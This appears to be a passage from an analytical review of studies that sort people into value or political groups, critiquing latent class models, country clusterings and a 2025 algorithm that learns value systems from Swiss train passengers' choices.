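Researchers rarely check whether a typology holds up in new data. Rudnev and colleagues complain that most value typologies are used once and then abandoned, whereas hundreds of authors have reused and retested questionnaires such as Schwartz's. Their own test uses three surveys, which cover 155,467 people in 32 countries in total. Of these countries, 22 took part in all three surveys.

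They first analysed each survey separately. AIC and BIC kept improving as they added classes, but the Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin test favoured five classes in every survey. They then compared each class with its counterparts in the other surveys by correlating the probabilities of its members' answers. The correlations ranged from 0.976 to 0.997. These are slightly weaker evidence of a match than they look, because some portraits appeal to nearly everybody, which would raise the correlation even between different classes.

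A stricter test checks whether members of a class, such as Growth, have exactly the same chance of giving each answer in every survey. The data did not fit this assumption. Rudnev and colleagues then held the chances equal across surveys for only the steadiest answers and let the rest vary. The likelihood-ratio test rejected this compromise too, but they accepted it because BIC rose by only about 0.01%.

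That percentage is a poor guide, because only the difference in BIC between two models matters. Statisticians usually regard a difference of ten points as very strong evidence, and here it is 752 points in favour of letting all the answers change. As in the eight-cluster study, this is partly due to the size of the sample, and the changes were mostly small. In 96% of the comparisons between surveys, the estimated chance of an answer shifted by at most ten percentage points. The classes therefore stayed broadly similar, though not identical.

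The distribution of the classes across countries was stable too. The Growth class included 31–35% of people in Western Europe, 24–30% in the Nordic countries, 10–15% around the Mediterranean and 6–7% in post-communist countries. The share of a country's people in any class changed by an average of four percentage points between surveys. Rudnev and colleagues had considered whether the economic crisis might shrink the Growth class, since it is larger in richer countries. Its share fell slightly in nine of the 22 countries, rose in two and moved in no consistent direction in the other eleven.

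Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the classification reflects "the natural structure of European societies". They have good evidence that the classes are not an accident of the 2008 sample, but they used the same questionnaire and the same kind of model each time. Stable classes can still be arbitrary divisions of a continuous distribution.

### Clusters in the United States and China

Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Schwartz values clusters in the United States and China*, looked for value groups outside Europe using a modified Schwartz questionnaire. According to Magun and colleagues, they ran a two-step clustering program on several American and Chinese samples and found four clusters that recurred across samples and in both countries. Rudnev and colleagues caution that it is unknown whether further samples, or Schwartz's other questionnaires, would give the same clusters.

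Magun and colleagues also criticize Lee and colleagues for naming each cluster after the values its members rated unusually high and ignoring those they rated unusually low. If the members of two clusters both prize achievement, but one group rejects tradition and the other is neutral about it, naming both clusters after achievement would hide the main difference between them.

Moors and Vermunt (2007), whose work Magun and colleagues also summarise, found different groups using a much shorter set of questions. They classified Europeans and North Americans by three questions on materialism and post-materialism. Broadly, materialists give priority to economic and physical security, and post-materialists to self-expression and having a say in decisions. One class consistently gave post-materialist answers, but no class consistently gave materialist ones. Three questions on this one contrast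 cannot reveal a group that stands out for its attachment to tradition or its concern for friends.

### Six political types in the American public

In *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, Feldman and Johnston (2014) also found six groups, although these are quite unlike the European ones. They argued that a single line from liberal to conservative cannot describe Americans' political attitudes. Using the 2000 American National Election Study, they applied factor analysis to find the separate dimensions, then latent class analysis to see how people combine them. Only about 40% of people held consistently liberal or consistently conservative positions across policy areas.

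*Factions and Parties in a Polarized Era* (Ensley and Morris, 2025) extends this approach to the nine presidential election years from 1992 to 2024. It fits a single latent class model to all the surveys together, using questions on topics including economics, race, immigration, abortion, religion, crime and child-rearing.

| Faction | 1992 | 2024 | Typical positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | 3% | 16% | Left on everything |
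| Liberals | 7% | 15% | Left on most subjects, but against affirmative action |
| Racial Liberals | 17% | 16% | Left on economics, race and immigration; religious and conservative on abortion and gay rights |
| Nationalists | 31% | 19% | Like Racial Liberals on economics and religion, but conservative on race and immigration |
| Libertarians | 21% | 15% | Right on economics, race and immigration; secular and liberal on abortion and gay rights |
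| Conservatives | 20% | 19% | Right on nearly everything |

Most of the questions are about attitudes to particular policies, so these are not strictly value groups. The child-rearing questions come closest to measuring values. Respondents choose which of two qualities matters more in a child, such as independence or respect for elders, and this choice resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness and conservation.

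The factions nevertheless show why it can help to group people rather than place them on one scale. Libertarians, Nationalists and Racial Liberals all rate themselves as moderate on average, at 4.5, 4.2 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7. A study that used only this scale would put them together, although they disagree about welfare, abortion and race. The factions also differ in party loyalty, which the model did not use. For instance, 90% of Progressives are Democrats and 78% of Conservatives are Republicans.

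However, the factions depend heavily on one question, about affirmative action. Progressives and Liberals give similar answers on most subjects but differ sharply on this one, with averages of 1.5 and 4.2. It also separates Racial Liberals from Nationalists, with averages of 1.5 and 4.6. No faction averages between 1.5 and 4.2. Without this question, the model might well have produced fewer or different factions.

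The agreement on six groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ensley and Morris concede that strict statistical criteria could justify more than six classes. They chose six partly because it was enough for studying the parties, and they noted that it matched earlier work. Their Progressives, Liberals and Conservatives also make up only 29% of respondents in 2000, whereas Feldman and Johnston counted 40% as consistent liberals or conservatives. Both analyses sorted respondents to the 2000 election study into six classes, but they did not use the same questions, and Ensley and Morris defined their classes from all nine surveys.

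Fitting one model to all nine surveys makes the factions' shares comparable over time, but it also assumes that each faction's views stay the same. The model can therefore show that the Progressives grew from 3% to 16%, but not whether Progressives in 2024 hold different views from those in 1992, or whether a new kind of voter has appeared.

Other surveys divide the public differently. Pew Research Center (2014) found eight groups, including two strongly conservative ones that disagree about Wall Street and immigration. Draca and Schwarz (2018), in *How Polarized are Citizens*, used machine learning on people's issue positions and reported stable types that include "Liberal Centrist" and "Conservative Centrist". The middle groups among Ensley and Morris's six factions combine left-wing and right-wing positions, so none of the six is centrist in this way.

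### Maps and clusters of countries

Magun and Rudnev (2010) point out in *Between-country and Within-country Variation of Basic Human Values in Europe* that researchers who compare countries often reduce each one to its average resident, plotted as a point. The best-known example is the map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which uses the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects, among other things, how much people care about religion and deference to authority. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, trust and participation.

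The map also shows regions, such as Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America and a Confucian region. In an early version, Inglehart and his colleague Wayne Baker drew the boundaries by hand, guided by the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations. The regions are informative, because countries with a common religious or imperial past tend to lie close together. But no clustering algorithm produced them, so a boundary doesn't mean that there is a gap in the data, and somebody who cared more about communist history, for example, could group the same points differently.

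*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from visitors to a website, who chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, it estimated nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers. It then put the preferences on a common scale and grouped the countries with Ward's method, a clustering algorithm.

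"The Moral Machine experiment" used hierarchical clustering to sort countries into three groups. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and has a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and several places with French influence. It has a stronger preference for sparing the young and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

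Ward's method can divide any set of countries into three, so the clusters alone don't show that there are three kinds of country. The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers, many of them young, male and university-educated, so they may not be typical of their countries. Country groups also depend on the questions asked. France, for example, is grouped with Catholic Europe on the Inglehart-Welzel map but with Latin America in the Moral Machine.

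### Cultural distance instead of clusters

Another option is to measure how far apart countries are without grouping them. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, borrowed a measure for this from population genetics. The fixation index is the share of all the variation in two populations that lies between them:

distance = (total variation − average variation within each country) / total variation

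Suppose 70% of people in one country and 50% in another answer yes to a question, and the countries have equal weight. Overall, 60% say yes, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The variances within the countries are 0.21 and 0.25, which average 0.23. The distance is then (0.24 − 0.23)/0.24, or about 0.04. This means only about 4% of the variation lies between the countries, even though their answers differ by 20 percentage points.

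Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to many questions from the World Values Survey to calculate other countries' cultural distance from the United States and from China. This avoids choosing a number of clusters or assigning borderline countries to one of them. Unlike a map, however, a list of distances from one country does not show direction, so two countries equally far from the United States may still differ greatly from each other.

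### Variation within and between countries

Inglehart and Welzel defend using country averages by arguing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". An ellipse showing the typical spread of people within a country covers only a small part of their map. But according to Magun and colleagues, Magun and Rudnev found that this does not hold for Schwartz's values in Europe, where country averages were much closer together than twice the standard deviation within a country. The countries' populations therefore overlap a great deal.

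Both findings can be correct. Inglehart and Welzel compare countries worldwide, which differ more than European countries do. Their questions also cover religion and sexual morality, and countries may differ more on these than on broad goals such as care for others.

The social scientists Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede offered another defence of national averages. They clustered regions by their values and found that regions of the same country frequently fell into the same cluster. Magun and colleagues reply that this analysis used regional averages and therefore ignored differences among individuals.

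Average scores can differ clearly between countries even when the scores of individual people overlap heavily. Suppose two countries' average scores on a value differ by half a standard deviation, and the regions within each country are alike. If we survey 1,000 people in every region, the standard error of each regional average is only about 0.03 standard deviations, so an algorithm could sort the regions by country almost perfectly. But if the scores follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score only 64% of the time.

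The European classes illustrate the same thing. In the six-class version, class 3 held 36% of the French and 4% of Russians. In a group with equal numbers of French and Russian people, nine out of ten members of this class would be French, even though most French people belong to other classes.

Magun and colleagues also tried to predict people's classes from their country, age, gender, education, family background and whether they lived in a big city. Together, these explained between 7% and 16% of the variation in the probability of belonging to each class. Age sometimes mattered more than country. With the other characteristics held constant, people over 70 were 24 percentage points more likely than those aged 15 to 20 to be in class 2, and 27 points less likely to be in class 4.

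A strong pattern among countries may not hold among individuals. Rudnev and colleagues found that, with Norway excluded as an outlier, the share of a country's people in the Growth class correlated with national income per person at between 0.81 and 0.91. In the six-class version, the closest equivalent is class 1. Living in Romania instead of Sweden lowered a person's probability of belonging to it by 23 percentage points, while having a university education instead of only a basic one raised it by just five.

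Describing a country by its mix of classes keeps some of the variety that an average loses. Magun and Rudnev (2013), in *Basic Human Values of Russians*, compared Russians with the populations of 31 European countries and concluded that Russia has much in common with countries of a similar economic level and recent political history. The mix of classes also shows that all six typical patterns occur in Russia, though some are rare. In the five-class version, however, Russia has almost no members of the Growth class, so whether every country contains every class depends on the classification used.

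To measure how varied a country is, Magun and colleagues used an index that is 0 when everybody belongs to one class and 1 when all classes are equally large:

evenness = (1 − Σₖ sₖ²) / (1 − 1/K)

Here sₖ is the share of class k and K is the number of classes. For Europe as a whole, the six shares give an index of about 0.91. The index tended to be higher in richer countries (its correlation with national income was 0.55), and country rankings were similar with three, four, five or six classes. Magun and colleagues suggest that development starts with a few people who adopt openness and self-transcendence, and that their number then grows. A single round of surveys can't confirm this because it doesn't follow countries over time. The index also doesn't measure how different the classes are from one another, so a country divided between strong and weak versions of the same priorities can score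 as high as one divided between opposite priorities.

### Which groups recur?

In the European studies, one recurring pattern combines openness with self-transcendence. It appears as class 1 in the six-class study, the Growth class in the five-class study and the growth clusters in the eight-cluster study. A pattern combining conservation with self-transcendence also appears in every study. Whether a study finds groups with no marked priorities, or with high or low scores on everything, depends much more on how the researchers treat response style.

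Groups with consistently left-wing or consistently right-wing views recur in American political surveys. The groups between them vary more, and the number of groups on each side depends on the questions asked. For example, Pew divided strong conservatives into two groups, while Ensley and Morris divided the left into two.

In all three European groupings, no group stands out for both conservation and self-enhancement, apart from people who score high on everything. We would expect such a group because security and power are next to each other on Schwartz's circle. Perhaps few Europeans have these priorities, or perhaps the 21 portraits are bad at identifying those who do. We cannot tell which from these studies, because all three used the same questionnaire.

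## Can value groups be learned from the choices people make?

When people rate value portraits, they say what matters to them. Choices provide a different kind of evidence, because taking one option usually means giving up something that another offers. In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns value groups from people's choices and from judgements about which option serves each value better. They tried it on a survey of Swiss train passengers.

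### One grounding, several sets of weights

The algorithm fits what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the value system of a society. This has one grounding shared by everyone, any number of value systems from one up to the number of people, and a rule that assigns each person to one of them. Each value system is a set of weights. In this model, two passengers can therefore differ over how much comfort matters compared with money, but not over which of two trains is more comfortable.

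The argument for assuming a common grounding comes from sociology. People who grow up in the same society learn what its values mean, and people in the same social group are likely to have similar priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a multicultural society may have no common grounding. Assuming one is safer for travel time and cost than for broad values such as humility.

The algorithm needs two sets of answers. For each value, people say which of two options serves it better, or that neither does. They also say which option they prefer overall. Different people can compare different pairs.

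### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by three scores, each based on counting disagreements between orderings. For any pair of options, δ is 0 if two orderings favour the same option or are both indifferent, and 1 otherwise.

Coherence measures how well the common grounding fits people's judgements about a value v. If person j made nⱼ such judgements and there are N people, then

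coherence(v) = 1 − (1/N) × Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) × Σ δ(grounding, j's judgement)

The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over all the values.

Representativeness measures how well the value systems fit people's overall choices. Let dⱼ(k) be the share of person j's choices on which value system k favours a different option, and let g(j) be the system of j's group. Then

representativeness = 1 − (1/N) × Σⱼ dⱼ(g(j))

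Conciseness measures how much the two most similar value systems differ. Let dⱼ(k, l) be the share of the pairs person j compared on which systems k and l disagree. Then

conciseness = minimum over k ≠ l of (1/N) × Σⱼ dⱼ(k, l)

Suppose four travellers each choose between two trains ten times, and there are two value systems, one favouring thrift and the other comfort.

| Traveller | Choices the thrift system matches | Choices the comfort system matches | Pairs on which the systems disagree |
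|---|---|---|---|
| Lea | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Max | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Nora | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Otto | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Lea and Max belong in the thrift group, and Nora and Otto in the comfort group. The thrift system matches 9 of Lea's choices and 8 of Max's, and the comfort system matches 9 of Nora's and 8 of Otto's, so representativeness is 0.85. If all four had the thrift system, representativeness would be 0.65. The two systems disagree on 20 of the 40 pairs, so conciseness is 0.5.

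The name "conciseness" is a little misleading because the formula doesn't count groups. It favours fewer groups only indirectly, since adding a group tends to produce two value systems that are nearly the same.

### Trading representativeness against conciseness

More groups usually mean higher representativeness and lower conciseness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balance the two by looking for the highest value of

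conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

among solutions whose grounding is as coherent as possible. In the example, this is 0.5/0.15, or 3.3. They adapted the ratio from the Dunn index, but they measure each person's distance from the group's value system rather than from other members, because two people who compared different trains have no answers in common.

Like the Dunn index, the ratio has no value for a single group, and a high ratio doesn't show that separate groups exist. Suppose travellers differ only in the weight they give to thrift, and these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For each pair of trains, there is a weight at which a traveller would switch from one train to the other, and these switching points are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two travellers whose weights differ by 0.2 then disagree on 20% of pairs. Suppose also that one answer in ten is a slip. If we divide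 the range of weights into equal bands and give each band the weight at its middle, the scores are as follows.

| Groups | Representativeness | Conciseness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The ratio is best with two groups, although the population has no groups. Without the slips, the ratio would be 4 for any number of groups.

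### How the algorithm searches

The model has two parts. The first, the grounding, is a set of small neural networks, one for each value, that calculate from an option's features how well it serves that value. The second is a set of weights for each group.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built their algorithm around a loop from MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models on the preferences of different groups. The loop, which resembles k-means, assigns each person to the group whose value system best reproduces their choices, then adjusts the weights and the networks to fit the people assigned to each group, and repeats.

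The adjustment needs scores that change smoothly, but a count of matched choices changes in jumps. The algorithm therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn each value system into probabilities, and applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option a person chose. The penalty is 0.11 for a confident correct prediction (p = 0.9), 0.69 for a guess (p = 0.5), and 2.30 for a confident mistake (p = 0.1). The algorithm also receives a reward for making the predictions of the two most similar groups differ.

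Without a further constraint, training could improve the networks' predictions by changing the meaning of "comfort" to whatever explains the choices. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty for grounding errors. The penalty for a value grows whenever coherence for that value falls below the best level reached so far.

Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show with a small example, restated here in terms of trains. Suppose a traveller ranks a slow train first for thrift, a regional train second and an express third, and reverses that order for comfort. Overall, the traveller prefers the slow train, then the express, then the regional train. One grounding gives the slow train 1 for thrift and 0 for comfort, the express 0 and 1, and the regional train 0.3 and 0.3. With weights of 0.6 on thrift and 0.4 on comfort, the slow train totals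 0.6, the express 0.4 and the regional train 0.3, which matches the traveller's overall order. A second grounding fits the judgements about thrift and comfort just as well but gives the regional train 0.3 and 0.7. The regional train's total then always lies between the other two, so no weights can put it last.

The judgements determine the order of the options on each value but not the distances between them, so the algorithm can set distances that make the choices easier to fit. The weights therefore depend on the scale it sets for each value and can be compared only between groups in the same solution.

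The assign-and-refit loop can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the algorithm runs it inside a wider search. For three groups, it keeps five candidate solutions in memory and runs for 200 rounds. In each round it picks a candidate, favouring the better ones, and sometimes mutates it. A mutation either deletes a group and scatters its members, or creates a new group and moves some people into it at random. It also adds noise to the weights and networks. The algorithm then refines the candidate with the loop. The result replaces an older candidate if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. At the end, the algorithm returns the best candidate in memory.

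### Swiss train passengers

The survey comes from a 2003 study of tilting trains by Vrtic and Axhausen. The data come with Apollo, a software package for modelling choices. Each of 388 people chose between two train routes nine times, which gives 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, fare, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). It was a stated-choice survey, so the answers show what people said they would choose rather than which tickets they bought.

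Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They used rules, rather than passengers' own judgements, to label which route served each value better. A shorter trip served time efficiency better, and a cheaper one served cost efficiency better. A route was more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer changes. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these two measures, they let the network determine which route was more comfortable.

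The grounding reached a coherence of 1 in every run. This shows that the networks learned the rules, but it can't show that passengers agree about what comfort is.

With a single group, representativeness was 0.807, and the weights were 0 for time, 0 for cost and 0.99 for comfort. Swiss passengers probably care about more than comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the model exploited the 28% of cases in which "comfort" could mean anything. The comfort network also received each route's travel time and fare, so in those cases it could use them to predict choices.

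With three groups, representativeness rose to 0.845. The next table gives averages over ten runs from different random starts.

| Group | Size | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Representativeness | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.865 | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.797 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.816 | 3% | 16% |
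| Everybody | 388 | – | – | – | 0.845 | 9% | 8% |

The paper reports this solution's conciseness as 0.429 in its results table but as 46.1% in the text, which describes it as the share of one value system's preferences that the others cannot represent. The table is more likely to be right, since 0.429/(1 − 0.845) is about 2.77, the ratio that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report.

The researchers largely chose the number of groups themselves. They tried maximums from 2 to 12, and the algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed. They attribute this weakness to assigning each person to the best-fitting group. Their ratio was highest for two groups, as in the smooth gradient above, but they preferred three because two groups raised representativeness only to 0.815, hardly better than with one group.

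### Groups of people or groups of trips?

Trip purpose is a useful check on the groups because the algorithm never used it. Business travel is strongly linked to the time group, which included some 20 of the roughly 37 business travellers, compared with about eight expected from a random division. The link between shopping and the cost group is much weaker, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it as 92% more shopping trips than average. The cost group has only about six shoppers, compared with three expected by chance, and a random set of 38 passengers would include six or more about 8% of the time. The pattern recurred from run to run, but every run used the same passengers, so the repetition adds little evidence. The cost group also had lower incomes and less access to a car, which fits its priorities better.

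Even the link with business travel doesn't show that passengers in the time group are a distinct kind of person. Employers often pay for business trips, and a late arrival can cost more than the fare. The same passenger might well take the fast train to a meeting and the cheap one to the shops. The survey recorded only one purpose for each passenger, so it can't distinguish people who care about time from trips on which time matters. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) starts from the view that value systems depend on context and proposes a way to represent this. On that view, the groups could be contexts that people move between.

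### How much did the groups improve the fit?

Using three groups instead of one raised representativeness by 3.8 percentage points. With nine choices per passenger, that is about one more matched choice for every three passengers.

Some of this gain may be luck. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not describe setting any choices aside for testing, so the scores seem to come from the same choices that the algorithm used to form the groups. Suppose two value systems disagree on four of a passenger's nine pairs, and the passenger has no settled preference on those four and answers at random. Each system will match two of the four answers on average. But if the algorithm assigns the passenger to whichever system fits the answers better, that system will match 2.75 of them on average. This raises representativeness by eight points through chance alone. Most passengers surely have more settled preferences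 than this, but chance could still account for a good part of the 3.8 points.

The comfort group's score of 0.865 is also less impressive than it looks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare it with the score of 0.807 when everybody is in one group, whose weights were almost the same as the comfort group's. In any population, if the passengers who fit a value system worst move to another group, the average for those who stay will rise.

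Each passenger's group is uncertain with so few choices. If one value system matches eight of a passenger's choices and another matches seven, the algorithm still puts the passenger wholly in the first group. Latent class models instead estimate the probability that a passenger belongs to each group, and choice modellers have fitted them to the same 388 people. Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025) reports a simple version, and Apollo's *LC with covariates output* (2025) reports one that also uses information about passengers to help predict their class.

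### The limits of weighted sums

In an appendix, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a single model to everybody, using the same networks but without constraining it to the three values. Its representativeness was 0.964, compared with 0.845 for the three groups. But its coherence was around 0.5 or lower for every value, no better than chance, so its outputs no longer represented time, cost and comfort. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values can express.

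This raises a serious objection to the groups. If a weighted sum describes people badly, the algorithm may add groups to make up for the wrong formula, and these will look like differences in values. Suppose all passengers follow the same rule: they take the faster train on trips over an hour and the cheaper one on shorter trips. One passenger is asked only about long trips and another only about short ones. A weighted sum of minutes and francs would put the first in a time group and the second in a cost group, though they would make identical choices if asked the same questions. Trips in the survey did differ widely, with travel times from 2 minutes to more than six hours and fares from 1 franc to 268, according to Apollo's data dictionary.

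The learned grounding can correct some of this because it can assign more value to a minute saved on a long trip than on a short one. The other results in the appendix suggest that much depends on the grounding.

| Model | Groups | Average coherence | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding learned first, then weights | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Grounding and weights learned together | 1 | 1 | 0.807 |
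| Grounding and weights learned together | 3 | 1 | 0.845 |
| Weak, fixed penalty for errors in the grounding | 1 | 0.83 | 0.895 |
| Weak, fixed penalty for errors in the grounding | 3 | 0.87 | 0.864 |
| No values | 1 | About 0.5 or lower | 0.964 |

The first two models both have one group and a perfectly coherent grounding, yet they differ by 5.7 points, more than the gain from adding two groups. A single group with a looser grounding also fits better than three groups with a strict one. With the weak penalty, three groups fit worse than one, although using the single group's solution for all three would fit equally well. This may be partly because the algorithm favors differences between groups, or because it settled on a slightly more coherent grounding. Either way, gaps of a few points between these models can arise without any difference in how varied people's values are.

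With the weak penalty, the groups also changed. Of the three, one weighted cost and comfort about equally (166 people), one favoured comfort (149) and one favoured cost (73). None put a weight above 0.12 on time, so the time group, which had the clear link to business trips, had disappeared. The comparison isn't exact, because a looser "cost" or "comfort" may include part of what counted as time in the strict model.

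The 0.964 does not prove that passengers share one set of preferences, though. Each passenger compared different trips, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, so a single function never has to rank the same two trips in opposite ways. A flexible enough function can score every chosen route high and every rejected route low, even if the passengers had nothing in common. The networks had roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, so they could have memorized many of them. Testing how much of the variety in preferences is real would require withholding some choices when training both the grouped models and the single model, then comparing how well they predict those choices.

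I think the objection is strong enough to put the three groups in doubt, but we can't tell from the appendix how much of the difference between them the objection explains. The business link suggests that at least some of that difference is real.

### Simulated firefighters and cars

A follow-up study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), did hold comparisons back. It extended the method to sequences of decisions, where each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken. People now compare whole courses of action. Each step is scored on how well it serves each value. These scores are summed over the course of action, and a group's weights combine the sums as before. For each group, the algorithm also learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

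The algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons, as in 2025. It then runs the learned policies, collects people's comparisons of the results, and uses these to update the groups. This should correct a model that fits the original comparisons but recommends actions its group would dislike. A new step merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, so the algorithm no longer has to use the maximum number of groups.

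The people were simulated in two settings. In one, firefighters respond to a burning building, and their actions are scored on two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. For example, finding out more about the building scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. In the other, driving a car involves trading off reaching the destination against the safety of pedestrians and the comfort of a smooth road.

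To create the societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took 50 evenly spaced sets of weights and worked out the best policy for each. When several policies reached the same compromise between the values, they kept only one of the sets of weights. This left 5 value systems for the firefighters and 14 for the car, and they created two or three identical people with each.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
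| Built-in value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Maximum number of groups | 10 | 15 |
| Groups found in ten runs | 4 (eight runs), 5 (two runs) | 4 (three runs), 5 (four runs), 6 (three runs) |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| Representativeness of the 2025 algorithm | 0.915 | 0.771 |

These scores come from half of each person's comparisons, which the researchers had kept out of the original data. The new algorithm predicted these comparisons well. The 2025 algorithm did worse, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that it failed to generalize. This is another reason to be careful with its scores on the Swiss passengers.

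The algorithm was less successful at recovering the number of groups. It found all five firefighter systems in only two runs out of ten, and never found more than six of the fourteen car systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences over the available courses of action. The conciseness scores support this, since the two most similar groups disagreed on only 4% or 5% of comparisons. If so, merging the systems makes predictions only slightly worse, but the number of groups found is weak evidence of how many value systems the society has.

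The researchers also built the simulated societies from discrete groups. Each person had one of 5 or 14 exact sets of weights, and everybody shared the same grounding. The test therefore measures how well the algorithm recovers existing groups, but not whether it would report groups in a society without any. To check that, the researchers would have to give each simulated person slightly different weights and run the same algorithm. When they built the firefighters' society, fifty evenly spaced sets of weights led to only five distinct compromises. People whose values vary smoothly could therefore still fall into a few distinct patterns of behaviour if the situation offers only a few good strategies.

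The 2026 study also changed the score that balances the two aims. It minimizes (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), partly because conciseness is often close to zero. When conciseness is near 0.05, the denominator barely changes, so the score depends almost entirely on representativeness. For the firefighters, the two formulas favor different algorithms. The 2025 algorithm had a conciseness of 0.163, so it does better under the older ratio, scoring about 1.9 against about 1.5 for the new algorithm. Under the newer formula, where lower is better, the new algorithm does better by 0.03 to 0.07.

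To reach that accuracy, the new algorithm also needed more comparisons from each person than any survey could collect. With the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list for the firefighters, 11 simulated people each make 300 comparisons in every one of 400 rounds. That is 1.32 million comparisons, or about 88,000 for each simulated person, whereas the Swiss passengers answered nine questions each. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would have to use far fewer questions.

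## Do values themselves form a continuum, and does that settle the matter for people?

In Schwartz's theory, the boundaries between his ten values are largely a matter of convenience. Epstein and colleagues quote a 2008 paper by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, which describes the circle of values as "a continuum of related motivations, like the circular continuum of colors". Red shades into orange, and a language could put the boundary between them elsewhere. In the same way, a researcher could treat the wish for excitement and the wish for pleasure as one value or as two.

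Even if values form a continuum, people may still fall into distinct groups. The circle of values describes which values go together across a population, and a population of sharply divided camps can produce the same circle as one with no divisions.

### From correlations to a map

Most of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a method that draws a map of the values. The researcher calculates the correlation r between every pair of values across all respondents, then turns it into a dissimilarity, such as 1 − r, so that a high correlation gives a small number. A program places the values as points on a flat surface and moves them until it can no longer improve the match between their distances and the dissimilarities.

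Suppose stimulation correlates at −0.4 with tradition, achievement correlates at −0.4 with benevolence, and the other four pairs are uncorrelated. The dissimilarities are 1.4 for the two opposed pairs and 1 for the rest. A square with sides of 1 has diagonals of 1.41, so the four values fit almost perfectly on its corners, with each value diagonally across from its opposite.

With more values the fit is never perfect. A number called Stress measures the mismatch:

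Stress = √[ Σ (d − δ)² / Σ d² ]

Here d is the distance between two values on the map and δ is their dissimilarity. A Stress of 0 means a perfect fit. Value researchers usually use an ordinal version, which fits the distances only to the order of the dissimilarities.

For a 1992 study, Schwartz surveyed 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries with a 56-item questionnaire. On maps of such data, each item is a point, and Borg and Bardi describe the result as a circle of wedge-like regions, one for each value. The researcher draws the lines between the wedges with the theory in mind, so a line need not follow a gap between the points. In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues used 57 items and data from 6,059 people in ten countries to divide the same circle into 19 values, for example by splitting security into personal security and the security of society. A later study of 49 cultural groups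 also found the 19 values in the predicted order.

We would expect this finer division if the original boundaries were arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the values are continuous, because distinct values can also be arranged in order around a circle. The best evidence of continuity would be survey items that fall between two neighbouring values, but whether any do depends on which items the researchers wrote.

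### How opposed are opposite values?

In raw ratings, people who rate one value highly tend to rate most other values highly too. In Borg and Bardi's five samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive. In a sample of British students, all of them were positive, including slight correlations between values on opposite sides of the circle. The circle still appears because multidimensional scaling places two values far apart if their correlation is low compared with the others, even if it is positive.

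Borg and Bardi found that centring the ratings first makes the circle rounder and lowers the Stress. Centring creates some of the opposition by itself, but it treats all ten values alike, so it can't explain why stimulation ends up opposite tradition rather than hedonism.

### A wave of correlations

The circle also predicts how values relate to other things, such as an attitude or a personality trait. Imagine an ideal case in which two coordinates describe each person. Coordinate a runs from conservation to openness, and coordinate b from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. The person's score on a value at angle θ on the circle is

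score = a × cos θ + b × sin θ

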